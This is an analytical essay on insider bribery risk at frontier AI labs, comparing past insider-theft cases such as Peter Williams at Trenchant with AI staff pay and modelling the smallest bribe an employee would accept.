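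Later in 2025 a hacking group published screenshots from inside the security company CrowdStrike. The hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay an employee $25,000 for access to the company's network. CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an insider who shared pictures of his screen, but said nobody had breached its systems. The hackers are the only source for the price, and they had an obvious reason to advertise that they pay well. Even if the figure is right, it was probably less than a few months' pay for a technical employee at an American security company.

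A far larger offer to a Tesla employee failed. In the summer of 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, travelled to the United States to meet a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's Nevada factory. According to the FBI's complaint, he wanted the employee to help put malware on the company's network so that his associates could steal data and demand a ransom. He offered $500,000 and later raised the offer to $1 million. The employee reported the approach to Tesla, which told the FBI, and the employee then helped investigators record further meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021, and the court sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

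The employee turned down $1 million, which was probably many years' salary. Kriuchkov's associates might never have paid, and the employee could have done little to make them. The refusal may therefore reflect distrust or fear of prison as well as honesty. The employee would have needed more than $1 million to accept that offer from that buyer. By contrast, support agents in Indore allegedly sold customer data for $200 a picture.

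### Rippling and Deel

Rippling and Deel are rival companies that sell payroll and personnel software. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, alleging that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager at Rippling in Dublin, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies this, and no court has decided the case.

The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025) describes O'Brien's sworn statement to the Irish High Court. He had applied unsuccessfully for a job at Deel in March 2024 and kept in touch with its chief executive, Alex Bouaziz. That September, O'Brien mentioned that he was thinking of leaving Rippling. He said Bouaziz suggested he become a spy instead, brought up James Bond and offered him €5,000 a month. O'Brien said he knew it was wrong. He said he exchanged messages with Bouaziz every working day, searched Rippling's systems for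 terms Bouaziz gave him, and sent back screenshots and recordings.

O'Brien said he received $6,000 from the spouse of Deel's chief operating officer in November 2024, and that later payments came in cryptocurrency. He said that when he again talked of leaving Rippling, Bouaziz asked him to continue for a few more months and told him Deel would invest in a business he had started.

CTech's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations* gives Deel's position. Deel admits the $6,000 payment but says it was a single payment for living expenses that O'Brien requested as he prepared to leave Rippling. Deel says it had no agreement to obtain confidential information, refused his request for more money, and did not review most of the material he sent. It also argues that O'Brien is an unreliable witness because his cooperation agreements with Rippling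 gave him financial incentives and protection from legal costs.

O'Brien received further payments, and the two companies disagree about why. Deel says its finance chief introduced him to a dealer in second-hand luxury watches, who could pay him for finding watches to buy. Rippling's partisan account, *Facing sanctions for obstructing court orders, Deel finally unveils a defense*, says the dealer's monthly payments were also about $6,000. They began in December 2024 and stopped in March 2025, when Rippling uncovered the alleged spying.

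In September 2026 a federal judge refused Deel's request to bar O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). In those counterclaims, Deel portrays O'Brien as a whistleblower whom Rippling pushed into lying, which Rippling denies.

If O'Brien received one payment in each of the five months, he made about $30,000. The alleged rate of €5,000 a month resembles a second salary, which he could earn only while he kept his job. An employee who sells information continuously needs to stay employed, so a good salary gives them a reason to stay as well as a reason to be honest. O'Brien wanted to leave, and by his account the buyer had to persuade him to stay.

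### Peter Williams

Williams resembles a senior technical employee at an AI lab more closely than anyone else in these cases. He is an Australian who worked for his country's signals intelligence agency and later joined one of the companies that became Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days, writes code that exploits them, and sells these tools only to the US government and selected allies. Like model weights, the tools are files that take a lot of skilled work to create but are easy to copy.

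His income is on record because he argued that money worries had contributed to his crimes. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. That averages a little more than $600,000 a year up to his dismissal in August 2025.

Williams made the first approach, using a false name to contact Operation Zero in April 2022. The Russian company buys zero-days and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the highest prices on the open market. His first contract was for about $240,000, less than five months' pay at his average rate. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), the company would pay him this money once it had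 confirmed that the code worked, and would pay more if the code kept working. He also agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month.

Williams went on to sell eight tools, each under a separate written contract. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised prices of $200,000 to $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits. That December he signed a contract for $2 million, which court documents describe as consistent with the advertisement. Operation Zero was paying the going rate for a tool, regardless of who sold it. It is unclear whether the buyer ever knew his real name or where he worked. If it did not, his salary cannot have affected its offers.

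The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, but Williams received only $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Much of the rest depended on the tools still working and on his continuing to support them, so he had to stay in touch with the buyer to collect it, as did the spies whom the KGB paid in instalments.

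Compared with his lawful pay, the proceeds were modest:

- $1.3 million received ÷ $2.25 million in pay ≈ 58 percent
- $4 million promised ÷ $2.25 million in pay ≈ 178 percent

Ames received about four times as much for spying as he earned in gross salary over the same years. Williams received less relative to his pay and risked far more lawful income.

The two sides gave the court different reasons for Williams's crimes. Williams wrote that he had suffered from depression, anxiety and burnout, though he did not present them as the cause. His brother said Williams had been under "significant financial pressure" as the family's only earner. Prosecutors blamed a growing "desire for more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels". They listed about $1.3 million of spending, including more than $718,000 on holidays, two luxury cars and a $300,000 down payment on a house in Washington.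 Williams's lawyer said he had been trying to compensate his family for his long absences at work.

These accounts are compatible, because someone who spends everything they earn can feel short of money at $600,000 a year, and a raise helps only until their spending catches up. Williams became general manager in October 2024 and earned more than $775,000 that year. He signed another contract with the Russian buyer the following June.

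High pay may also have helped him hide the proceeds, since a Porsche and a $1.5 million house would not have looked strange for an executive on his salary. The first known warning came in October 2024, two and a half years after his first sale, when the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its stolen code.

Trenchant had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company later dismissed one of his subordinates, whom it reportedly suspected of stealing tools, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the man took the blame. Williams could see all activity on the secure network, including its logs. People with such wide access tend to be senior and therefore well paid, so the employees whose high salaries are supposed to keep them from temptation are often the ones who could do the most damage and hide it most easily.

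In June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, even though he knew the FBI was investigating. He delivered it days before he met agents to discuss the thefts. At a second interview in August, they showed him the contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 the court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors requested. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that Williams had sold those he thought "least likely to create harm", and that prosecutors could not show he meant them to reach a foreign government. In 2026 a Californian judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of espionage for lack of similar proof but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, Law360 reported in *Ex-Google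 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Trenchant's loss is less certain than Williams's pay. The U.S. Department of Justice put the loss at $35 million in its own release on the sentencing, also titled *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and noted that Williams had admitted this figure. But the figure began as Williams's estimate to the FBI of the value of two of the eight tools. His lawyer complained that the government had provided a summary of the losses only the day before sentencing. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, and the court eventually ordered $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported.

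Williams received 3.7 percent of Trenchant's loss if the loss was $35 million, or 11.5 percent if the $11.3 million in restitution is a better measure. He received less than Trenchant lost for ordinary commercial reasons. Trenchant could sell a working tool to several governments and charge for supporting it. Williams sold to a broker that needed to make its own profit, and he had no practical way to ask for references or sue over a missed payment. The broker resold some of his tools, and Williams recognised code he had sold being used by another broker, in South Korea.

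### Payments compared with salaries and losses

The table leaves out the DuPont case because the documented sum went to a middleman. A dash means there is no sound basis for a figure.

| Insider | Payment | Compared with lawful pay | Victim's loss | Payment as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karabasevic (AMSC) | $1.7m over six years, promised as salary | – | over $550m (court finding) | 0.3% |
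| South Korean chip engineers | new salaries from Chinese firms (press reports) | 3 to 5 times previous salary | at least 300bn won in one case (alleged) | – |
| Coinbase support agents | $200 a photograph; at least $500,000 in all (alleged) | over two weeks' pay per photograph | $307m in one quarter (company accounts) | about 0.2% |
| CrowdStrike employee | $25,000, agreed (hackers' claim) | – | – | – |
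| Tesla employee | $1m, offered and refused (FBI complaint) | – | none | – |
| O'Brien (Rippling) | about $30,000 (alleged; Deel admits $6,000) | – | – | – |
| Williams (Trenchant), received | $1.3m (court documents) | 58% of pay over the same period | $35m (admitted) | 3.7% |
| Williams (Trenchant), promised | up to $4m (court documents) | 178% of pay over the same period | $35m (admitted) | 11% |

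Low-paid staff sold access for small sums, but those sums were large relative to their pay. A support agent in Indore would have earned nearly five months' pay from ten photographs. Williams received much more money, but it mattered much less to him because his salary already paid him more than that. If bribes had to keep pace with salaries, he should have held out for a large multiple of his pay.

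Payments followed salaries most closely when the buyer was hiring a person. A Chinese chipmaker that wants to hire an engineer has to beat that engineer's current salary. When the buyer wanted a file, as Operation Zero did, it based the price on the file. An AI lab's salaries might therefore make it expensive for a rival to hire away a researcher who has algorithmic insights, without affecting what a broker would offer for a copy of the model weights. Salaries could still affect whether anyone accepts the broker's offer.

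The share of the loss is a rough guide at best. Coinbase's $307 million is the company's own expenses rather than the thieves' gain, and Sinovel's contract would also have paid for real work. But only enormous errors would change the general result. Even if AMSC's true loss had been a tenth of what the judge found, Karabasevic's six-year salary would have been about 3 percent of it.

Williams is the only insider here whose high salary is documented, so his case cannot show how often high pay fails to deter insiders. Other people at Trenchant had access to valuable tools, and nobody knows how many considered selling one but decided they had too much to lose. The Tesla employee's refusal is public only because the FBI made an arrest. Williams's first contract does put an upper limit on the lowest price he would have accepted. While earning several hundred thousand dollars a year, he was willing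 to risk his career and his freedom for about $240,000 and the prospect of more.

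## What frontier AI staff earn, set beside those payments

Average pay at the leading AI labs is now at least double what Peter Williams earned at Trenchant. Anthropic spent $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), or about $1.28 million a year. OpenAI's staff received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, on top of their salaries. In 2026 dollars, everything Moscow paid Ames would cover about five years of an average Anthropic employee's pay, and Hanssen's cash and diamonds would cover about fifteen months.

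### Pay at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It published the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. An amendment a week later added results for July to September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average is

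$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ÷ 3 months ≈ $107,000 a month

This figure is probably a little low. Anthropic was hiring quickly and must have had fewer than 5,300 people for most of the quarter. Private companies also often award shares that vest only if the company goes public, and they record no cost for them until it does. If Anthropic had such awards, the $1.7 billion leaves them out. The $1.7 billion also cannot include the $2.0 billion that Anthropic recorded that quarter for its donation-matching programme, since that charge is larger than the whole pay bill.

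OpenAI's $1.5 million is an average across about 4,000 employees and covers only shares (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Salaries for many of its advertised jobs start above $200,000, so total pay averaged at least $1.7 million. CTech reported that some research and engineering staff also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the share awards at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public.

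OpenAI expected its total stock pay to keep rising by about $3 billion a year until 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025). The 2025 total was about $6 billion, so the forecast implies about $9 billion for 2026. That would raise the average above $1.5 million per person unless the workforce also grew by at least half.

The most famous offers came from Meta, which disputes the reports about them. In 2025 newspapers reported that it had offered one researcher up to $1.5 billion over six years, but a Meta spokesman called this inaccurate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had offers of that size. Such packages also pay out over several years, so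 someone who leaves early normally collects only part of the total. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

A venture capitalist quoted by Fore put the share grant for a researcher outside this small group at $2 million to $4 million at a well-funded startup. That range is a better guide to what an ordinary research scientist can expect than the pay reported at Meta.

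### From average pay to personal wealth

Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 on 19 November 2026. At that price, its employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). That is 34 times the company's average annual spending per employee, and most of the difference comes from the rise in the share price.

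Companies record the cost of share awards at their value on the day of the grant. If the price then rises, the employee gains and the recorded cost stays the same. Most of Anthropic's awards were options, which give the holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion awards of other kinds, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. At the offer price these were worth

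1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

An employee with 100,000 options at the average purchase price would have held options worth $8 million at the offer price. The accounts would have recorded a cost of at most $291,000 for them, because companies normally set the purchase price at the estimated value of a share on the day of the grant, and the right to buy a share cannot be worth more than the share.

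Few employees have close to the mean of $44 million, because the early ones hold so much. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 people, slightly more than half the staff, had more than $10 million. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports that 598 of them had at least $100 million. The median holding is therefore probably not far above $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 or so people below $10 million together hold at most $25 billion, about 11 percent of the total. About 200 people have less than $1 million. Hill's figures come from a model, and CNBC's count of people with at least $100 million was lower, at 400 or more.

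The $44 million average could be too high for current staff, because former employees may hold some of the options and awards. It could also be too low, because staff may own shares from options they have already exercised. The larger total of $433 billion reported in the press includes the seven founders, who have about $20 billion each, and uses the higher closing price from the first day of trading.

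SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, made a similar number of people rich when it went public in June 2026. About 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million, Fortune (2026) reported, and the thousands of new millionaires included welders. But SpaceX is mainly a rocket company, so these fortunes are weak evidence of what xAI's researchers earn.

### Vested shares, unvested shares and cash

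A dismissed employee generally keeps vested shares and loses unvested ones. In the technology industry, grants commonly vest in equal parts over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of an initial period called a cliff. None of the estimates of Anthropic employees' wealth separates vested from unvested shares, but the company's growth gives some idea of the split.

Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so at least 4,300 of the 5,300, or 81 percent, have joined since. If their grants vest evenly over four years, they had all vested less than half of their first grant when the company listed. The few hundred who joined much earlier have probably vested most of theirs. Dismissal would therefore reduce the largest fortunes at Anthropic by the smallest proportion.

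Shopifreaks reported that OpenAI has been removing its vesting cliffs. An engineer dismissed after eleven months would lose the entire grant under a one-year cliff, but would keep almost a quarter of it without one. Removing the cliff makes a job offer more attractive and slightly reduces what a new recruit would lose by misbehaving in the first year.

Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so someone with $10 million on paper may still have trouble paying for a house. A public listing lets them sell on the open market, though often after a delay of several months. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35 percent after it reports its 2026 results. An employee with $10 million in stock could sell $1 million of it on the first day and $3.5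 million a few months later, before tax, if enough of the shares had vested.

Share sales on this scale could make employees either harder or easier to bribe. They remove one common motive, an urgent need for cash, which first led Ames to the Soviet embassy. But they also leave employees with less wealth that depends on the lab's success, who would therefore lose less money if a leak ruined the company.

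The value of what remains can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, closed at $97.17 and were at about $88 four days later. Someone with 100,000 shares had by then lost about $2.35 million on paper since the opening, more than Hanssen received in his whole career as a spy.

### What dismissal would cost three insiders

Forfeitable pay is the money an employee would lose if dismissed, which consists of unvested equity plus future pay above what their next-best lawful job offers. No lab publishes this figure, so the three estimates below are for invented but plausible employees. They ignore tax and assume that the share price stays the same and that no other frontier lab would hire someone dismissed for betraying their employer.

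The first is an engineer who joined six months ago on a salary of $300,000, with a $2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years without a cliff. An eighth of the grant has vested. The engineer's next job, outside the frontier labs, would pay $200,000. Over the three and a half years left on the grant, the loss is

$1.75 million in shares + $100,000 × 3.5 in salary = $2.1 million

The second is a researcher who joined Anthropic early and holds $60 million in shares, three-quarters of them vested. New awards and salary would bring in $1.5 million a year if the researcher stayed, compared with $500,000 elsewhere. Over three years the loss is

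$15 million in shares + $1 million × 3 in pay = $18 million

The third is a contractor with no shares who earns $60 an hour, or about $125,000 a year. OpenAI advertised the same hourly rate for an engineering internship. The contract has a year left. After dismissal, the contractor would need three months to find work that pays 10 percent less, and would lose about $31,000 during the search and $9,000 over the remaining nine months.

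| | New engineer | Long-serving researcher | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | $1.75m | $15m | none |
| Future pay above the next-best job | $0.35m | $3m | $0.04m |
| **Forfeitable pay** | **$2.1m** | **$18m** | **$0.04m** |
| Vested equity, normally kept | $0.25m | $45m | none |

The researcher's loss is about 450 times the contractor's, and a lab might depend on people who would lose even less. On the same assumptions, an outsourced support worker on $5,000 a year, like those in Indore who allegedly sold Coinbase's customer data, would lose about $1,600. A lab's average pay is therefore a poor guide to its exposure if a buyer can get what they want from someone who isn't on the lab's payroll.

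The estimates depend most on the share price and the vesting schedule. The engineer's forfeitable pay falls to about $1.2 million if the share price halves and rises to almost $3.9 million if it doubles. If all of the researcher's shares have already vested, the researcher's forfeitable pay drops from $18 million to $3 million, although the researcher's wealth is unchanged.

The $2.1 million also depends heavily on the assumption about other labs. A well-regarded engineer who left on good terms could probably get similar pay from a competitor, which might also replace the unvested shares. Losing the job would cost that person almost nothing. The $2.1 million is at risk only if the reason for the dismissal becomes known, so an employee who expects the company to keep a theft quiet has less to fear than the table implies.

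An insider risks more than forfeitable pay. A criminal court can also imprison them and order payments that come out of vested wealth, as happened to Williams. But some people may care less about losing shares than the value of those shares suggests. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs, and the size of the company's donation-matching charge suggests that many others plan to give too. Someone who has promised half of their shares to charity would personally lose only the other half, though they might care just as much about the charity.

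### Two ways to convert an old bribe into a new one

The simplest comparison adjusts the old payments only for inflation. On that basis, Ames's $6.7 million and Hanssen's $1.6 million are small beside the wealth of frontier AI staff. Ames got less from almost nine years of spying than the median Anthropic employee holds in shares, and his first payment, worth about $155,000 today, equals six weeks of average pay at the company. The median paid offender in Herbig's database received less than $100,000 over a whole career, though the older payments would be worth more in today's money. Anthropic spends more than that on an average employee in a month.

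The other method keeps the ratio of bribe to salary the same. Ames received about 36 times his annual salary, and 36 times Anthropic's average pay is about $46 million. The table applies both methods and includes Williams because his job most resembled a senior post at an AI lab. His multiple uses his average pay of about $620,000 a year.

| Payment | In 2026 dollars | As years of average Anthropic pay | Multiple of the insider's own annual pay | Same multiple of Anthropic pay | Same multiple of OpenAI pay |
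|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, first payment | $155,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $1.1m | $1.4m |
| Ames, total received | $6.7m | 5.2 | 36 | $46m | $61m |
| Hanssen, total received | $1.6m | 1.2 | 9 (estimated salary) | $11.5m | $15m |
| Williams, total received | $1.3m (not adjusted) | 1.0 | 2.1 | $2.7m | $3.6m |

For Ames, the second method gives a price about seven times higher than the first because Anthropic's average pay is about 6.9 times his salary, which was worth about $186,000 in 2026 dollars. The ratio depends only on pay, so a closer study of his case could not settle which price is right.

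The two methods are the extremes of a single formula. Let P be the old payment in today's dollars, s the spy's salary in today's dollars, w the pay of the AI employee, and e a number for how strongly bribes rise with pay. The new price is then

P × (w ÷ s)^e

If e = 0, pay doesn't affect the bribe, and another Ames would cost $6.7 million. If e = 1, doubling pay doubles the bribe, and the price is $46 million. A value of 0.5 gives about $18 million. Using e = 0 is reasonable if the buyer bases the price on what it is buying or on what it usually pays, while e = 1 is reasonable if sellers judge an offer by how many years of their own work it would replace.

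Past cases are weak evidence that e is low. Ames and Hanssen were on the same grade but received very different totals, and Operation Zero paid Williams the advertised rate for his exploits. If Williams had demanded the same multiple of his pay that Ames received, he would have asked for $22 million. A reliable estimate of e would need many insiders with widely different salaries who sold similar things, and no such set of cases exists.

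The second method also depends on whether AI employees count their shares as pay, a question that doesn't arise for a civil servant. Ames's salary in today's money is close to the $200,000 at which many OpenAI salaries start. If AI employees see their shares as a windfall, 36 times pay is about $7 million, and the two methods give almost the same result. If they count the shares, the figure is $61 million. Researchers at the same lab could reasonably differ on this, depending on whether they can sell their shares and how much they expect the price to fall.

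Both methods also start from the total, which Ames could not have foreseen when he made his first sale. Even by the second method, his first payment is equivalent to only about $1.1 million at Anthropic, less than a fortieth of the $46 million. A criminal gang could afford that, since Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee $1 million in 2020. A security team that used the $46 million figure would conclude that only a wealthy state could afford to bribe its staff.

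The payments can also be compared with estimates of the pay each person would forfeit. Ames's $6.7 million is three times what the new engineer stands to lose, but only a little more than a third of what the long-serving researcher does. Hanssen's $1.6 million is less than either of them would lose, but 40 times the contractor's loss.

### Hiring the person openly

A rival company that wants what a researcher knows can usually offer the researcher a job. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The researcher can then lawfully bring the new employer much of the value of an algorithmic insight as general experience, including a sense of which approaches are likely to fail.

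Open hiring therefore puts a market price on an engineer's knowledge. To attract the new engineer described above, a rival would have to replace $1.75 million of unvested shares and match the $300,000 salary. Suppose it offers the same salary and $3 million in shares over four years, or $4.2 million in all. It would get four years of work as well as the knowledge. A bribe would bring it no work, and would have to compensate the engineer for a risk of prison that the job offer doesn't carry. A sensible company would pay a bribe only if it were much cheaper than the job offer, or if it wanted the engineer to stay at the other lab and keep reporting.

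The cost of hiring someone also limits what a buyer should pay to get the same knowledge in secret. If several people at a lab understand a training method and one of them would move for $4.2 million, it makes little sense to bribe another with $10 million to describe it. The reported Meta offers suggest that the limit is much higher for knowledge that only a few senior researchers have. Even an enormous offer does not secure that knowledge for long, since the researcher who left Meta after a year could take what they had learned there to the next employer.

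This market is open mainly to other companies. A criminal group cannot put a researcher on its payroll in San Francisco, and a foreign intelligence service that wants to stay hidden cannot offer one a job under its own name. Some researchers would also refuse, at any salary, to move to another country or work for a company with ties to its government. These buyers cannot hire at the lawful price, so that price is a weaker limit on what they might pay.

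A job offer is also not a lawful way to buy a copied file. An engineer who brings a competitor's model weights to a new job exposes both the engineer and the new employer to prosecution. Sinovel was prosecuted after it hired the engineer who had downloaded AMSC's code. The weights also have no market price, because the labs generally sell access to their best models but not the weights themselves. A buyer of stolen weights would compare the asking price with the cost of training a similar model, which is at least tens of millions of dollars. The buyer could therefore be willing to pay far more than any amount in the table, even if the insider would have accepted much less.

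## How pay changes the smallest bribe an employee would accept

High pay raises the smallest bribe an employee would accept, but usually by a much smaller proportion than the difference in pay. If a scientist would lose $6 million on dismissal, a technician would lose $300,000, and both fear prison equally, the scientist's minimum bribe is only about twice the technician's. It can even fall below zero if the scientist already wants to leak the secret. High pay can raise the minimum far more if money means less to people who already have a lot of it. In that case, a researcher worth $60 million might refuse anything under $100 million.

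### Crime, bribery and the fear of dismissal

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so is greater than they could get by spending their time in other ways. Expected utility is the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

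Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. Y includes "psychic" income, such as the pleasure of revenge, as well as money. Becker converted a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on their freedom. A year in prison therefore usually costs a person more if they could earn more outside.

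Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this reasoning to police officers, auditors and others who can take bribes. If the job pays more than these people could earn elsewhere, they lose the difference when they are dismissed. Olken, in *14.770*, an MIT lecture on corruption, gives the premium that exactly offsets a bribe:

premium = bribe × (1 − p) ÷ p

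To offset a $1 million bribe, an employer must pay a premium of $2.3 million if the chance of detection is 30 percent, and $19 million if it is 5 percent. Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer recover this cost by charging workers a fee equal to the premium when they take the job. In theory, the employer could then make the fee enormous and almost stop checking on people, but Olken notes that a high fee would encourage the employer to dismiss workers without cause.

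Economists call pay above the market rate an efficiency wage when the employer offers it to get better work or conduct. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained why it may fail. A worker who can walk straight into an equally good job loses nothing by being dismissed. One firm can solve this by paying more than the others, but once they all raise pay, the only remaining penalty is the time it takes to find another job. In their model the wage has to exceed unemployment benefit and the cost of effort by

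g × (a + b + r) ÷ q

where g is what a worker gains from a year of shirking, a is the yearly rate at which unemployed people find jobs, b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, r is the interest rate and q is the rate at which the employer detects shirkers. Suppose b is 0.2 and r is 0.05. For a worker who would need a year to find an equal job (a = 1), the extra pay is 1.25 × g ÷ q. For one who would need a month (a = 12), it is 12.25 × g ÷ q, almost ten times as much.

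After inflation, OpenAI's average stock pay is about seven times what Google reported in 2003, according to TechSpot, but for a researcher who could move to Anthropic or Meta, the relevant comparison is with pay there. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that dismissal carried no stigma, though they accepted that stigma could deter misconduct even when jobs were plentiful.

### The smallest acceptable bribe

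These ideas give a formula for an employee's reservation price. Let p now be the employee's estimate of the chance of being caught, W the employee's forfeitable pay, and D the money value of prison and disgrace. Let m be the moral cost, the sum that would make up for guilt or disloyalty if there were no risk.

An honest employee keeps W. An employee who accepts a bribe B keeps both W and B if nobody finds out. On capture, the employee loses both and also suffers D. The moral cost arises either way. The employee is indifferent between honesty and betrayal when

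(1 − p)(W + B) − pD − m = W

so the smallest acceptable bribe is

B = [p(W + D) + m] ÷ (1 − p)

The formula assumes the employee is risk-neutral, meaning they value a 10 percent chance of $1 million at $100,000. When D and m are zero, the formula is the same as Becker and Stigler's condition.

Suppose the scientist and the technician both put D at $5 million, have no moral objection and expect a 30 percent chance of capture. Their prices are:

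- scientist: 0.3 × ($6m + $5m) ÷ 0.7 ≈ $4.7m
- technician: 0.3 × ($0.3m + $5m) ÷ 0.7 ≈ $2.3m

The scientist has twenty times as much pay to lose as the technician but asks for a bribe only twice as large, because fear of prison accounts for most of the technician's price. If dismissal were the only penalty, the scientist would want $2.6 million and the technician about $130,000.

The $5 million is a guess, but Peter Williams's prison sentence of seven years and three months gives a sense of its scale. Someone who could otherwise earn $200,000 a year would lose $1.45 million during that sentence. The remaining $3.55 million would compensate for the loss of freedom, at about $490,000 a year. For someone who could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere, the lost earnings alone would be about $3.6 million. High pay can therefore raise the smallest acceptable bribe through fear of prison as well as fear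 of dismissal, but fear of prison has this effect only if other employers would also pay that person well.

If both employees think they have only a 5 percent chance of being caught, the scientist's price falls to about $580,000 and the technician's to $280,000. Each extra dollar of forfeitable pay raises the price by p ÷ (1 − p) dollars, where p is the employee's estimate of the chance of being caught. The increase is 43 cents when p is 30 percent, about 5 cents when it is 5 percent, and nothing when it is zero.

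Better detection can therefore be much cheaper than higher pay. Suppose new monitoring persuades the technician that the chance of capture is 10 percent rather than 5, which raises the technician's price from $280,000 to $590,000. To get the same increase through pay alone, the lab would have to raise forfeitable pay from $300,000 to $6.2 million.

Anthropic has been spending more on detection. It hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). If all 56 earned $500,000 a year, the figure in Ma's headline for former intelligence officers, their pay would total $28 million a year, or about $5,300 for each Anthropic employee. Nobody outside the company can say how much these hires increase the chance of catching a thief, and they deter only people who believe they are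 effective.

The chance of capture also depends on colleagues, who may report what they see. Olken gives a simple example in which that chance equals the share of staff who are honest. The premium needed to offset a $1 million bribe is then about $111,000 if a tenth of the staff are corrupt, and $1 million if half are. This may help explain how bribery could have spread through the Coinbase support centre in Indore, where plaintiffs allege that team leaders took part.

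### When the employee wants to act

The moral cost m is negative for someone who wants to carry out the act, perhaps because they want to harm the company or believe the public should know its secrets. If m is −$5 million, the employee would turn down up to $5 million for the chance to act without risk. The table adds this case to the earlier ones.

| Perceived chance of capture | Moral cost | Scientist's price (W = $6m) | Technician's price (W = $0.3m) |
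|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | $4.7m | $2.3m |
| 5% | 0 | $0.58m | $0.28m |
| 30% | −$5m | −$2.4m | −$4.9m |
| 5% | −$5m | −$4.7m | −$5.0m |

A negative price means the employee would act without a bribe. To bring the scientist's price up to zero, the lab would have to raise forfeitable pay from $6 million to $11.7 million if the scientist puts the chance of being caught at 30 percent, or to $95 million if the scientist puts it at 5 percent.

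Pay is a weak defence against employees motivated by grievance or conviction, because they lose it only if caught but are certain to get the satisfaction of acting. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, satisfaction worth $1 million to an employee offsets the risk to $3.3 million of pay they would forfeit. At 5 percent, it offsets the risk to $20 million. Guilt works the same way in the lab's favour. At a 5 percent chance of being caught, $1 million worth of guilt deters a loyal employee as much as having an extra $20 million to lose, and it does not depend on the share price.

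### If money matters less to the rich

The formula assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is unrealistic for people whose wealth ranges from almost nothing to hundreds of millions. Economists often use logarithmic utility instead, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds as much satisfaction as going from $10 million to $20 million.

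Let Y be the employee's wealth, and suppose that capture would leave a tenth of it. With no moral cost, the smallest acceptable bribe satisfies

(1 − p) × ln(Y + B) + p × ln(Y ÷ 10) = ln(Y)

which gives

B = Y × (10^(p ÷ (1 − p)) − 1)

At a 30 percent chance of capture, the smallest bribe an employee would accept is about 1.7 times their wealth. Someone with $1 million would want $1.7 million, and a researcher with $60 million would want about $101 million. At a 5 percent chance, the bribe falls to 13 percent of wealth, or $130,000 for the first person and $7.7 million for the second.

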